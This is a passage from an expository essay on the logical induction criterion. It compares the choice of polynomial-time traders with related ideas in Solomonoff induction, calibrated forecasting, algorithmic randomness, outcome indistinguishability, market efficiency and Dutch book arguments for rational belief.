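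This reply doesn't work for logical induction, because the criterion covers every trader in the class, however artificial its program. But the objection does less damage here. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is useless to a person who needs an answer, whereas a market that withstands a trader that takes n^100 steps withstands more than it has to. Since a market must outcompute all its traders, the objection affects how much computation is needed to meet the criterion, but not the criterion's guarantees.

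A more serious problem for the appeal to Cobham and Edmonds is that logical induction limits a trader's running time by a polynomial in the day number n, while their thesis concerns time relative to the length of the input, which for a number is its number of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* shows why length matters by comparing two old methods. Euclid's method for finding whether two numbers have a common factor takes at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Trial division, which looks for factors of a number by testing every smaller number, takes about as many divisions as the number itself. It soon becomes impractical, since a number with 60 binary digits is already larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Trial division is an exponential-time method by the usual standard, but a trader on day n has time to use it on the number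 n because the number of divisions is only about n.

Whether the traders can factor numbers therefore depends on how one lists the questions. Let the nth sentence be "the smallest prime factor of x ends in a 7".

- If x is the number n, a trader can find the factor by trial division, so every logical inductor must learn the sequence.
- If x is a number with n digits, trial division can take about 10^(n/2) steps, and a logical inductor has to learn the sequence only if some trader can predict it with a much faster method.

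A 400-digit number comes up on day 400 in the second list, but not before day 10^399 in the first.

A defender of the definition can answer that n is the age of the market, not the input to a problem. A trader who takes n² steps on day n then has resources polynomial in the market's age, which is a reasonable way to model a rival with limited means. But this defence no longer rests on the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, which is about the length of a problem's input. It depends on what counts as a day, and the re-timing theorem shows how much can change when days are defined differently.

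Garrabrant and colleagues also allow any computable deductive process, however fast or slow. By day n, one process might have published all theorems with proofs of up to n characters, and another those with proofs of up to 2^(2^n) characters. If the process publishes the nth sentence of a sequence by day n anyway, pricing it correctly by then is no achievement. So limiting the traders to polynomial time does not determine how far in advance of the proofs the prices become accurate.

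Fixing the deductive process removes much of this freedom. If the permitted length of proofs grows by one character a day, each day corresponds to a fixed proof length regardless of the traders, and renumbering the days can no longer turn polynomial-time traders into exponential-time ones. The class of traders then determines whether, when the deductive process has reached proofs of n characters, prices must already reflect patterns that take 2^n steps to find, or only those that take polynomially many steps, such as n³.

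### The universal machine in Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction with *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method for predicting sequences of bits that also depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice. The method considers every program that might be producing the sequence and gives a program of length L the weight 2^(−L). A program's length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the *universal machine* that runs it.

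The standard defence of the choice of machine is the *invariance theorem*. Changing the machine increases the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most a constant, because one can add a program that makes the new machine simulate the old one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence therefore also changes only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that the choice matters only for short sequences.

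But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that some machines lead to predicting a one after a long run of zeros, because on those machines "zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros forever". The problem is worse for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's weights to choose its actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) describe machines for which AIXI misbehaves drastically in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and they know of no invariance theorem that would limit the effect.

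To compare the choice of universal machine with the choice of traders, we need to know what it corresponds to in logical induction. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing weights for a fixed pool of predictors. Suppose a predictor loses −log p points when it gave probability p to the bit that came up. Then the weighted mixture's total loss exceeds that of a predictor with weight w by at most −log w points. With base-2 logarithms, this limit is 3 points for a weight of 1/8 and 10 points for 1/1,024. There is no such limit for a predictor outside the pool.

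The weights correspond to the order in which LIA lists its traders. The proven limit on a trader's gains is much higher for traders later in the list, but it is always finite. The order is therefore harmless in the same sense as the choice of universal machine, although limits this large guarantee little in practice.

The choice of trader class can matter more than the choice of universal machine. The trader class corresponds to the pool, and changing it can have an effect that no constant bounds. In the daily puzzles, a logical inductor may misprice every bit by 50 cents on the day it comes up, whereas a market built against exponential-time traders makes such errors only finitely many times.

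Some differences between trader classes disappear in the long run. Every decidable sentence has the same price in the limit, whether the market withstands linear-time or exponential-time traders. The re-timing theorem also ensures that the prices of any logical inductor eventually respond to patterns that only exponential-time traders can detect. But the delay the theorem allows, from day n to day 2^(2^n), grows without limit, whereas the constant in the invariance theorem is fixed for a given pair of machines.

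Solomonoff's method can include all computable predictors in its pool, but the resulting mixture is not computable. The standard defence against the charge that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary is that predictions based on different machines converge with more data. Neth argues that uncomputability undermines this defence, because nobody can compute those predictions and the computable approximations do not always converge. Logical induction keeps the market computable, so it must leave out some computable traders, but computability alone does not require the limit to be polynomial time.

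## Limited testers in forecasting, randomness and finance

No computable market can withstand every computable trader. Putnam pointed to a similar conflict in 1963, when he criticised *inductive logic*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's search for formal rules on how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Statisticians, computer scientists and economists have since faced the same question of which testers a prediction should have to satisfy.

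### Every computable method misses a pattern

Putnam required a method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. In the simplest setting, the method receives a growing sequence of 0s and 1s and each day assigns a probability to the next bit being 1. It detects a pattern if the probability it assigns to the actual next bit tends to 1.

No method meets both conditions, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Take any computable method, and let each bit be one to which the method gives a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable, because each bit can be found by running the method, but the method never does better than a coin toss on it.

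For example, after n bits, k of them 1s, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1. If we choose a 1 whenever the rule gives exactly 50%, we get the following sequence.

| Day | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 |

The bits simply alternate, yet Laplace's rule never gives the right one more than 50%.

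The counterpart of the trader here is a rival predictor that knows the pattern. The conflict remains even if the rivals have limited computing time. Producing n bits of the troublesome sequence takes n runs of the method, so if the method runs in polynomial time, so does a rival that predicts every bit. A method that detects all polynomial-time patterns therefore needs more than polynomial time, just as a logical inductor does. With more time, a method can detect them all, for example by taking a weighted average over a list of all polynomial-time predictors.

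Solomonoff's approach does not provide a best prediction method that belongs to the class it competes with. It uses weights that a program can approximate from below, by producing better and better lower bounds, and some of these weightings do as well as any other, up to a constant factor. But a prediction is a ratio of two weights, and Sterkenburg shows that a program cannot approximate these ratios from below. If it could, we could build a computable sequence by adding 1s until the program's lower bound for another 1 passed 50%, then adding a 0, and repeating. The method would then favour a 1 just before every 0. Giving the predictors a device that solves the halting problem doesn't help, because the diagonal argument then applies to methods that use the device.

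Putnam proved that nobody can design a method that detects every pattern. But the pattern that his proof constructs for each method is built from that method's own predictions, so a method could miss it and still detect every pattern that scientists care about.

Mercier and colleagues find a different obstacle, which involves no rivals. Putnam also wanted inductive logic to use a language rich enough for science, which should include at least arithmetic. In 1982, the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir developed probabilities for such a language. Their probabilities assign 1 to every truth of arithmetic. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, this means that no formula of arithmetic can define them, and no program can even approach them in the limit. Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to *Gaifman's condition*, which requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit,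 as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it.

If we drop this condition and require probability 1 only for theorems, we return to probabilities that are at best computable in the limit. A program that could compute them could construct a complete, consistent theory of arithmetic. It would go through all sentences and add either the sentence or its negation, whichever it first found to leave the whole list with a positive probability. Kurt Gödel proved that no program can construct such a theory.

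Logical inductors avoid this obstacle because their prices give every theorem probability 1 only in the limit. The limit also violates Gaifman's condition. For each n, Peano arithmetic proves that none of its proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction, so the price of that sentence tends to $1. But if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that none of its proofs of any length ends in a contradiction, and the price of this general claim tends to a limit below $1.

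### Calibration and the choice of days

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for other forecasts. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed in the 1980s that forecasts should also be calibrated on selected days, such as Sundays or days after rain. The rules for selecting days correspond to the traders. They must be restricted, because if a rule could pick exactly the rainy days, every forecaster who was ever unsure would fail the test. Dawid therefore considered computable rules that use only the current forecast and what has happened before.

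He proved that if two computable forecasters both pass all these tests on the same weather, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero. Otherwise, on infinitely many days one would give a probability of rain at least, say, five percentage points higher than the other's. A computable rule could select those days, and the frequency of rain on them could not match both sets of forecasts. This appeared to give probabilities an objective basis, with computability as the only restriction on the tests.

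David Oakes showed in 1985 that no forecaster who follows a fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence of weather. In the simplest version of the argument, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster then fails at least one of two simple selection rules, one that picks the days with forecasts below 50% and one that picks the other days. This weather is computable if the forecaster is.

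Assuming that the real weather is computable would not help, because the counterexample is computable too. The assumption is also hard to justify. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". However, real weather does not respond to forecasts, so Oakes's proof is not evidence that a forecaster will fail in practice.

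The weather in Oakes's argument works like the liar sentences, and continuity again helps. If the forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%, it rains every other day. A rule that selects forecasts below 50% exposes the error, but a rule whose weight changes gradually between 49% and 51% gives nearly equal weight to both kinds of day, and it rains on about half of them. In 2005, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer turned this into a general method called *defensive forecasting*. They consider a bettor whose stake on rain depends continuously on the forecast. If the bettor would bet on rain at every forecast, the forecaster says 100%. If the bettor would always bet against rain, the forecaster says 0%. Otherwise, the stake is zero at some forecast, and the forecaster announces that one. LIA's MarketMaker does the same for many sentences at once.

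Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can also be calibrated on any sequence, with probability 1, by drawing each forecast at random, as long as the weather cannot depend on that day's draw.

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about a much wider range of tests. For any test that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would be likely to pass, some randomised forecasting method is at least as likely to pass, even if the forecaster using it knows nothing about the weather. Passing a test known in advance is therefore weak evidence of expertise. LIA also passes by working out its testers' bets in advance. Its prices become informative about mathematics because some of those bets are informative and because it checks the bets against published proofs.

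### Sequences that look random to fast bettors

Selection rules miss some patterns that a bettor can exploit. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that for any countable list of selection rules, there is a sequence in which the 1s never fall behind the 0s, yet half the bits are 1s in every infinite subsequence the rules select. Suppose that, for each m, the list has a rule that selects the next bit whenever the 1s lead by exactly m. The lead must then grow without limit. Otherwise, it would return infinitely often to some value m that it eventually never drops below, and the rule for m would select only 1s from some point on.

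Suppose the 1s in a sequence of bits never fall behind the 0s and their lead grows without limit, but the share of 1s approaches 50%. A bettor who starts with $1 and stakes $1 on a 1 at even odds for each bit always has $1 plus the lead, so they never go broke and their wealth grows without limit. If the lead after a million bits is 1,000, the bettor has $1,001, but only 50.05% of the bits are 1s. Testing with bets is thus stricter than testing with frequencies, even when the bettors need hardly any computing power.

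Claus-Peter Schnorr put time limits on such bettors around 1970. Each bettor starts with $1 and may stake any part of its money on the next bit, at even odds. A sequence is *random* for a class of bettors if none of them can make unlimited money on it. Jack Lutz later used these bettors to measure sets of computational problems. A set counts as small if a single bettor in the class makes unlimited money on every member.

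A polynomial-time bettor's running time is limited by a polynomial in the number of bits so far, much like a trader's limit on day n. Some sequences are random for all of these bettors but computable with more time. To construct one, we list the bettors with clocks, as in LIA, and give them weights with a finite sum. We then always choose a next bit on which their combined weighted money does not grow. If the total would be $1.10 after a 1 and $0.90 after a 0, the next bit is a 0. No bettor on the list can make unlimited money, because its weighted share never exceeds the total, which never grows.

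We can compute the nth bit in roughly n^(log n) steps, which is quasi-polynomial, by letting slower bettors join only late. Slightly more than polynomial time is therefore enough to produce a sequence on which every polynomial-time bettor fails. This needs no assumption about P and NP, whereas pseudorandom generators need one because they must run in polynomial time themselves.

The same construction gives an example for logical induction without unproved assumptions about π or cryptography. Given a logical inductor, we choose the bits to defeat bettors who can also read its prices. The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies then implies that the price of "the nth bit is a 1" on day n tends to 50 cents. As with the liar sentences, the sequence is made for one market, and another market with more computing time could learn it.

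### Predictions that a class of distinguishers cannot refute

In complexity theory, the counterpart of the trader is a *distinguisher*, a program designed to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits predictions of whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives either a patient's real outcome or one drawn at random with the predicted probability. Let A be a class of distinguishers and ε a tolerance, such as 10%. The predictor satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* if every distinguisher in A answers "yes" with the same probability in both cases, to within ε.

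Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient program can tell which are which. A predictor that gives each patient a 50% chance of survival then satisfies the definition for efficient distinguishers, although it is wrong about all of them. A price of 10 cents for each remote digit of π is wrong in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues construct such predictors by repeated auditing. If some distinguisher can tell the predictions from reality, they use its success to determine the direction in which to correct the predictions. Each correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so about 1/ε² corrections are enough for a tolerance of ε. For a tolerance of 10%, that is about a hundred corrections, however complicated the true probabilities are.

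The computation required depends on both the size of the distinguishers and how much they are allowed to see. A circuit's size is its number of basic logical operations, s is the maximum distinguisher size, and d is the number of bits that describe a patient. Constant factors are omitted, including those in exponents.

| What the distinguisher can see | Size of a predictor that suffices |
|---|---|
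| the patient and the outcome | s/ε² |
| also the prediction for this patient | s/ε² |
| predictions for q patients of its choice | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| the predictor's whole program | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

In the last row, the distinguishers' size is a fixed power of d plus the length of the predictor's program.

The jump in the third row is probably unavoidable. A distinguisher that can query the predictor can use the predictor's correct answers to easy questions to check its answers to harder ones, then use those to check still harder ones. Simple distinguishers can therefore force the predictor to solve problems much harder than they could solve themselves. Dwork and colleagues prove this assuming there is no fast way to count the groups of k points in a network that are all connected to each other. They conclude that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the program,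 since historical predictions alone allow much weaker tests.

### Supersimulators

In the first two rows of the table, the predictor is larger than the distinguishers. The same is true of an older result by Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) states this result as follows. Every function that assigns probabilities to n-bit inputs has a simulator of size about s/ε² that fools all distinguishers of size s, meaning that none of them gains an advantage of more than ε on randomly drawn inputs.

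There seemed to be good reasons why the simulator must be larger than the distinguisher. For any simulator size, there is a target function that is only slightly harder to compute but that no simulator of that size predicts well. A distinguisher just large enough to compute the target can then tell the simulator's output from the target's.

Nevertheless, every target has a *supersimulator*, which fools distinguishers much larger than itself. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), Dwork and Tankala give an example with a tolerance of 10%. Every target then has a simulator of some size s that fools all distinguishers of size up to s^100. The size s may depend on the target, but it is at most n raised to an exponent of about 10^300, which is the same for all targets.

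A supersimulator's size may depend on the target, whereas the earlier objection fixes the size first and then picks a target slightly too hard for it. We can start with a small simulator and test it against distinguishers up to the hundredth power of its size. If one succeeds, we build its correction into the simulator, which makes the simulator larger, and test again against distinguishers up to the hundredth power of the new size. As in the medical audits, we can make only about 1/ε² corrections. When no distinguisher succeeds, we have a supersimulator.

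A logical inductor, by contrast, always needs more time than its traders, because the liar sentences are about its own prices. The two results are compatible because a supersimulator's target stays fixed while the simulator grows. A large distinguisher can compute the simulator's predictions, but this helps only if the predictions reveal an error about the outcomes. Predictions about liar sentences always reveal such an error, because the price determines whether the sentence is true. A larger simulator could learn liar sentences only if they stayed fixed as it grew, just as a market can learn another market's liar sentences but not its own.

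The standards also differ in strictness. A distinguisher with an advantage of 9% does not count against a simulator with a tolerance of 10%. A trader that gains one cent per trade on average can repeat the trade forever, so it exploits the market if its losses are bounded.

Traders with far more computing time than a market uses may well be unable to exploit it on sentences that are not about its own prices. For example, pricing each possible value of every remote digit of π at 10 cents takes almost no computation, yet as far as anyone knows, even exponential-time traders could not profit from those prices.

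### Efficient markets and P = NP

Economists call a market *weakly efficient* if nobody can make money by predicting future prices from past ones. Maymin (2009), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, argues that whether a market is efficient in this sense depends on how hard it is to search for trading strategies. Checking whether a strategy would have made money takes one pass through the data, but the number of strategies is huge. If a strategy decides whether to buy based on which of the last five days prices rose, there are 32 possible patterns and about 4 billion strategies.

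However, a large number of strategies doesn't make the search hard. Maymin points out that one can quickly find the best strategy for a single asset by adding up the returns that followed each pattern and buying after the patterns with a positive total. He therefore adds more assets and a budget, and asks whether some set of purchases costs at most B and earns at least K. This is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

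This step has several weaknesses. If traders look back a fixed number of days, the list of patterns stops growing, so Maymin must assume that they look back further as the data accumulate. The knapsack problem is hard only when the amounts have many digits. With 1,000 possible purchases and a budget of $10,000, a standard method that tracks every possible amount spent, to the cent, needs about a billion steps. Most importantly, a market can be efficient because there is no pattern to exploit. If price changes are independent coin tosses, no strategy has an expected profit, whether or not P = NP. LIA's prices also withstand all polynomial-time traders in either case.

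For the other direction, Maymin tries to use an efficient market to solve a hard logical problem. He turns each condition, such as "a or b or not c", into an order to buy A, buy B or sell C, where filling one part cancels the other two. He argues that an efficient market would find a way to fill all the orders if one existed. Exchanges do not offer such orders across different securities. The argument also assumes that the market quickly finds any profitable combination, which is a much stronger assumption than that past prices do not reveal future ones.

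Maymin predicts that more data will leave more patterns undiscovered. He illustrates this with the strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers, which returned −6.56% in 1927–1940, 3.65% in 1941–1965 and 5.10% in 1965–1989, while the database grew from 125,000 to 1,753,000 entries. Three periods are too few to separate the effect of more data from the effects of other changes in those decades, including changes in computers.

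*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from computational difficulty. It proves that determining whether a market will reach a given state is, in general, among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which probably take exponential time. Traders therefore cannot extract the information in past prices, and the market is efficient in practice. Maymin would call the same market inefficient because the patterns are still there. Much of this disagreement disappears once one specifies which traders the market is efficient for.

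### Efficiency for traders with limited memory

Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy that uses only those resources can profit. They study traders who remember the last m price changes and guess whether the next will be up or down.

For every m, some market is efficient for traders with memory m but not for those with memory m + 1. An example for m = 1 is a market whose price changes come in groups of three. In each group, the first two changes are independent coin tosses, and the third is a rise if the first two were alike and a fall if they differed.

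| First change | Second change | Third change |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | up |
| up | down | down |
| down | up | down |
| down | down | up |

A trader who remembers only the last change cannot predict the next one better than chance, but one who remembers the last two can predict every third change. One change is not enough because the next is equally likely to be up or down whether the last was a rise or a fall. Proving this difference between the classes requires no unproved assumption, unlike proving the corresponding claims about cryptographic keys.

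Hasanhodzic and colleagues also let traders affect prices. A correct guess moves the price change one unit towards zero, and a wrong guess moves it one unit away. Trading with limited memory can then create bubbles. In one market, repeated trading by the best strategy with memory 2 made some price changes grow much larger, while trading with memory 3 did not.

Traders with short memories can also create opportunities for those with longer ones. In the market constructed for the proof, a trader's score is the number of correct guesses minus the number of wrong ones, and the best long-memory strategy gains 2 points per cycle. It still gains 2 if another long-memory trader has traded first, but it gains 4 if a short-memory trader has.

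This happens because the market has two stretches that look alike to a long-memory trader but continue in opposite ways, so the trader cannot profit from what follows. The short-memory trader can predict a change of size 30 in only one of the stretches, and its trading reduces that change to 29. The long-memory trader can then use the difference to tell which stretch it is in. Another long-memory trader would have reduced both changes to 29 and left the stretches indistinguishable.

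Hasanhodzic and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the technological arms race among trading firms. But their model is very simple. It has one good with a repeating pattern, counts correct guesses instead of money, and has traders act one after another with no mechanism for setting prices. In LIA, all traders order at once and the MarketMaker sets the price, so the result does not show that weak traders make a logical inductor easier for stronger ones to exploit.

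## Inexploitability as a standard of rational belief

Unlike economists, who use efficiency to describe markets, Garrabrant and colleagues use inexploitability to judge a reasoner. They think the criterion describes part of good mathematical reasoning by someone who cannot work out every consequence of what they know.

This judgement is based on an older argument about betting, which Garrabrant and colleagues weaken to cover reasoners who do not know every theorem.

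### The Dutch book argument

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, because anyone whose beliefs break these laws will accept bets that are certain to lose money. The argument treats a degree of belief as a fair price. Someone who believes A to degree q will buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true.

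Suppose someone will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price in dollars equal to their degree of belief in the claim. If they believe to degree 0.4 that a coin will land heads, and also to degree 0.4 that it won't, a bookie can buy both tickets from them for 80 cents. One of the tickets must pay $1, so they lose 20 cents however the coin lands. If both degrees were 0.6, the bookie could sell them the two tickets for $1.20 and again gain 20 cents. Only degrees that add up to 1 prevent this. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and one can also be made against anyone whose degrees of belief violate the other laws of probability. No finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws.

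A guaranteed loss here means a loss in every logically possible case. A theorem is true in all of them, so a person who sells a ticket on a theorem for 90 cents is certain to lose 10 cents. To be safe, the person must price every theorem at $1, which requires knowing which statements are theorems. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, the philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the other person does not.

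Suppose you price "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" at 50 cents, and a bookie who has computed the digit takes the winning side. You are in much the same position as someone who bets on a coin that the bookie has already seen. Under the Dutch book argument, however, only the bet on π is irrational, even though you had no way to tell which side would win, because the coin could have landed the other way but the digit could not have been different.

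### Limiting what the bookie can do

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard that applies the laws of probability only to implications someone has already worked out. The bookie may use no more logic than the bettor. This removes the demand for omniscience, but it also permits almost any price for a theorem that nobody has proved. Eells found flaws in Hacking's solution, though he too called for a weaker version of the Dutch book argument. Both hoped that reasoners who are approximately safe from bookies would also reason approximately well.

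Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookie's computing time instead of its knowledge. They were partly inspired by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that any account of uncertainty about logic must consider computational complexity. A polynomial-time program can contain any finite list of theorems, so some traders always contain theorems that market prices don't yet reflect.

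The logical induction criterion allows these traders to win a limited amount of money. If a market prices a theorem at 90 cents for 1,000 days and at $1 from then on, a trader who buys a share every day gains $100. Under the original argument, the market would count as irrational after losing the first ten cents. The logical induction criterion allows even the full $100 loss, because the trader's gains stop growing. A computable market can meet the criterion because of this tolerance of limited losses and the time limit.

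In another respect the criterion is stricter than the original argument. A Dutch book has to make money in every possible case, but a trader can exploit a market with unlimited gains in only some plausible worlds, as long as its losses are limited in all of them.

### Ten desiderata from one criterion

The best argument for the criterion is that many other desirable properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted a reasoner to have under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors to meet only two of these, computability and approximate inexploitability, and then proved that they also satisfy versions of ten more.

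| Desideratum | What it asks of a reasoner |
|---|---|
| Coherence in the limit | final probabilities that obey the laws of probability |
| Approximate coherence | probabilities that nearly fit known logical relations before anyone proves the sentences |
| Statistical patterns | a probability of about 10% for each value of an unpredictable digit |
| Calibration | claims given a probability of 70% turn out true about 70% of the time |
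| Non-dogmatism | no final certainty without proof |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | a positive probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list |
| Universal inductivity | predictions that match Solomonoff's method, given enough time |
| Approximate Bayesianism | conditional probabilities that behave roughly as Bayes' theorem requires |
| Introspection | accurate beliefs about its own beliefs |
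| Self-trust | greater trust in its later beliefs than in its present ones |

Several of these desired properties were proposed decades ago. The statistician I. J. Good discussed approximate coherence in 1950, and the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed introspection in 1962. The properties come from different fields, and nobody had derived them from a rule about betting against polynomial-time programs.

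The theorem on universal inductivity shows how strong some of the results are. Suppose the language contains symbols for an endless sequence of bits about which the axioms imply nothing. Let M(σ) be the weight that Solomonoff's method gives to sequences beginning with the finite string σ, and P_∞(σ) the price that a logical inductor gives to the same claim in the limit. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every string σ,

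P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

The final prices also give positive probability to the set of sequences that encode complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, a set to which Solomonoff's method gives probability zero.

Self-trust relates the market's current probabilities to its own future prices. For large n, the market's day-n probability for φ, conditional on its price for φ being above 80 cents on some much later day, is at least about 80%. A reasoner without this property would expect more thinking to lead it into error.

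Garrabrant and colleagues compare this argument to the case for Bayesian probability, where many good properties also follow from a single ban on Dutch books. The comparison is fair, but the ten results are less independent than the table suggests. Each proof describes a trader that would profit if the property failed, and the class is so large that it usually contains such a trader. The results therefore show how rich the class is, as well as how well chosen the idea of exploitation is. They also show that meeting the criterion is sufficient for these properties, but not that it is necessary.

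One can accept the argument without thinking that losing bets is irrational in itself. The criterion is then a compact way to obtain calibration, coherence and the other properties, and the traders are a device for proofs.

Five of the 17 desiderata remain. One is Gaifman's condition. No computable method can satisfy both this condition and coherence in the limit, so the criterion can't be faulted for lacking it. Two others concern efficiency and the choice of what to think about, and logical inductors meet neither.

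The last two desiderata are harder to judge, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their status unclear. One is the ability to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false can answer that certain elliptic curves would exist, although everything follows from a contradiction. The other is the ability to use old evidence to support a new theory. A physicist can count Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity, although astronomers knew about the orbit long before the theory.

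### Whether rationality depends on the bookies

A person alone on an island cannot lose money to a bookie but can still have inconsistent beliefs. Ramsey's explanation of the Dutch book accounts for this. Someone who can be made to lose in every case values the same option differently depending on how it is described, even if no bookie is there to exploit it. In the coin example, the two tickets together are worth exactly $1, yet their owner will sell them for 80 cents.

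This answer works for many of the mistakes that polynomial-time traders correct. A market that prices φ at 40 cents and its double negation at 50 cents is inconsistent whether or not anyone trades on the difference. But the answer doesn't explain why only some mistakes count. In the puzzles with a new key each day, pricing a bit at 50 cents is a mistake that exponential-time traders can find and polynomial-time traders presumably cannot, even though the bit and its price are the same in both cases.

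A defender of this standard can accept that rationality is relative to a level of ability. We don't call a child irrational for missing a proof that a professional would find, and a standard for limited reasoners needs a similar allowance. The time bound on traders then sets how much ability the standard requires.

However, every market that runs in polynomial time loses to some polynomial-time trader, because the trader can compute the market's prices and bet on liar sentences about them. If rationality required withstanding all polynomial-time traders, no polynomial-time reasoner could be rational. A defender of the standard could instead test each reasoner against a weaker class of traders, such as quadratic-time traders for a reasoner with considerably more time. Nobody has shown how much more time the reasoner needs, so this version of the standard is still incomplete.

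### Bets that the market would win

The philosopher Alan Hájek points out a gap in the Dutch book argument. Suppose again that someone prices heads and not-heads at 40 cents each. A bookie can buy both tickets from this person, who is then certain to lose 20 cents, but a generous stranger could sell both tickets to them at the same prices, and they would be certain to gain 20 cents. If the possible loss counts against these beliefs, it is not obvious why the possible gain doesn't count in their favour.

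The same symmetry appears in logical induction. Every polynomial-time trader has an opposite, which sells whatever the first trader buys and buys whatever the first trader sells. If the first trader exploits a market, the market can make unlimited money from the opposite trader at limited risk. A market that meets the criterion therefore cannot make unlimited money at limited risk from any polynomial-time trader.

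Hájek repairs the argument by including bets that a person considers favourable as well as those they consider exactly fair. People who obey the laws of probability can then also have guaranteed gains, for instance by paying 80 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. But they never accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, whereas people who break the laws do.

This repair carries over to logical induction. Suppose a trader always trades at prices at least as good for the market as the posted ones, and still makes unlimited gains with limited losses. If it placed the same orders at the posted prices, it would do at least as well in every world, so it would exploit the market in the ordinary sense. Such traders therefore cannot exploit a logical inductor either. A logical inductor can also make unlimited gains itself, for example from someone who sells it a share of "1+1=2" for 50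 cents every day after the proof has appeared.

### Losses of any finite size

Setting every price to zero on day 23 would let a trader collect a billion shares of "1+1=2" for nothing. It would also make both φ and its negation free, which is the simplest kind of Dutch book. But the market would still be a logical inductor if it was one before.

Changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion. Suppose, for example, that we change every price on day 23 to zero and a trader exploits the changed market. A copy of the trader can place no order on day 23 and use zero wherever the trader's later formulas mention a price from that day. The copy makes the same trades at the same prices on every other day. It misses only the gain or loss from one finite order, so it exploits the original market. The same argument works in reverse, with the copy using the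 original prices for day 23 instead of zero, since a program can contain a finite list of them.

Any finite run of finite price lists, however unreasonable, is therefore the beginning of some logical inductor, so the criterion can never show that a price posted on a particular day is irrational. It applies only to the whole infinite sequence, while people usually want to know whether a belief is reasonable now.

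This tolerance has some merit. A Bayesian reasoner who assigns a true claim probability zero can never recover by conditioning on evidence, whereas a logical inductor can price a theorem at zero one day and at nearly $1 the next. Permanent errors are worse than temporary ones, and the criterion distinguishes between them, but it counts even an error that lasts a billion years as temporary.

In an online discussion of the theory, a critic argued that this weakness affects everything the criterion implies. Each theorem holds because of particular traders, and on any day LIA has taken only finitely many traders into account, so infinitely many of the promised properties don't yet have a trader to enforce them. The critic drew a comparison with two methods for finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to move quickly towards the answer, while the other method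 tests all fractions in an arbitrary order and eventually comes as close as one likes. Both converge, so one can't tell from a proof of convergence alone which is useful.

Defenders of the theory replied that much of theoretical computer science is about behaviour in the limit, and that an existence proof is a reasonable first step. They also argued that some delay is unavoidable, because two hypotheses that first disagree on day 1,000,000 look the same until then. Bayesian methods can therefore also take arbitrarily long to find the right one. And a single trader can, for example, enforce logical relations among a growing set of sentences, so withstanding even finitely many traders may be very valuable.

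The criterion cannot be strengthened to require a day after which no trader can do better than, say, double its stake. Consider a list of 1,000 sentences for day n, each saying that it is the cheapest in the list that day, with ties going to the earliest. Exactly one is true, and no other is cheaper. In a logical inductor, the 1,000 prices add up to nearly $1 for large n, so the true sentence costs at most about a tenth of a cent. Some trader has that sentence's number written into its program, so it can buy the sentence and turn $1 into about $1,000. With a list of a million sentences, a trader can turn $1 into about $1 million, and such opportunities never stop arising.

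LIA already provides a separate limit for each trader through its weights and budgets. Learning theory uses similar bounds, which limit how many mistakes a method makes but not when it makes them. If LIA lists its traders by the length of their programs, it can lose less on simple patterns than on complicated ones.

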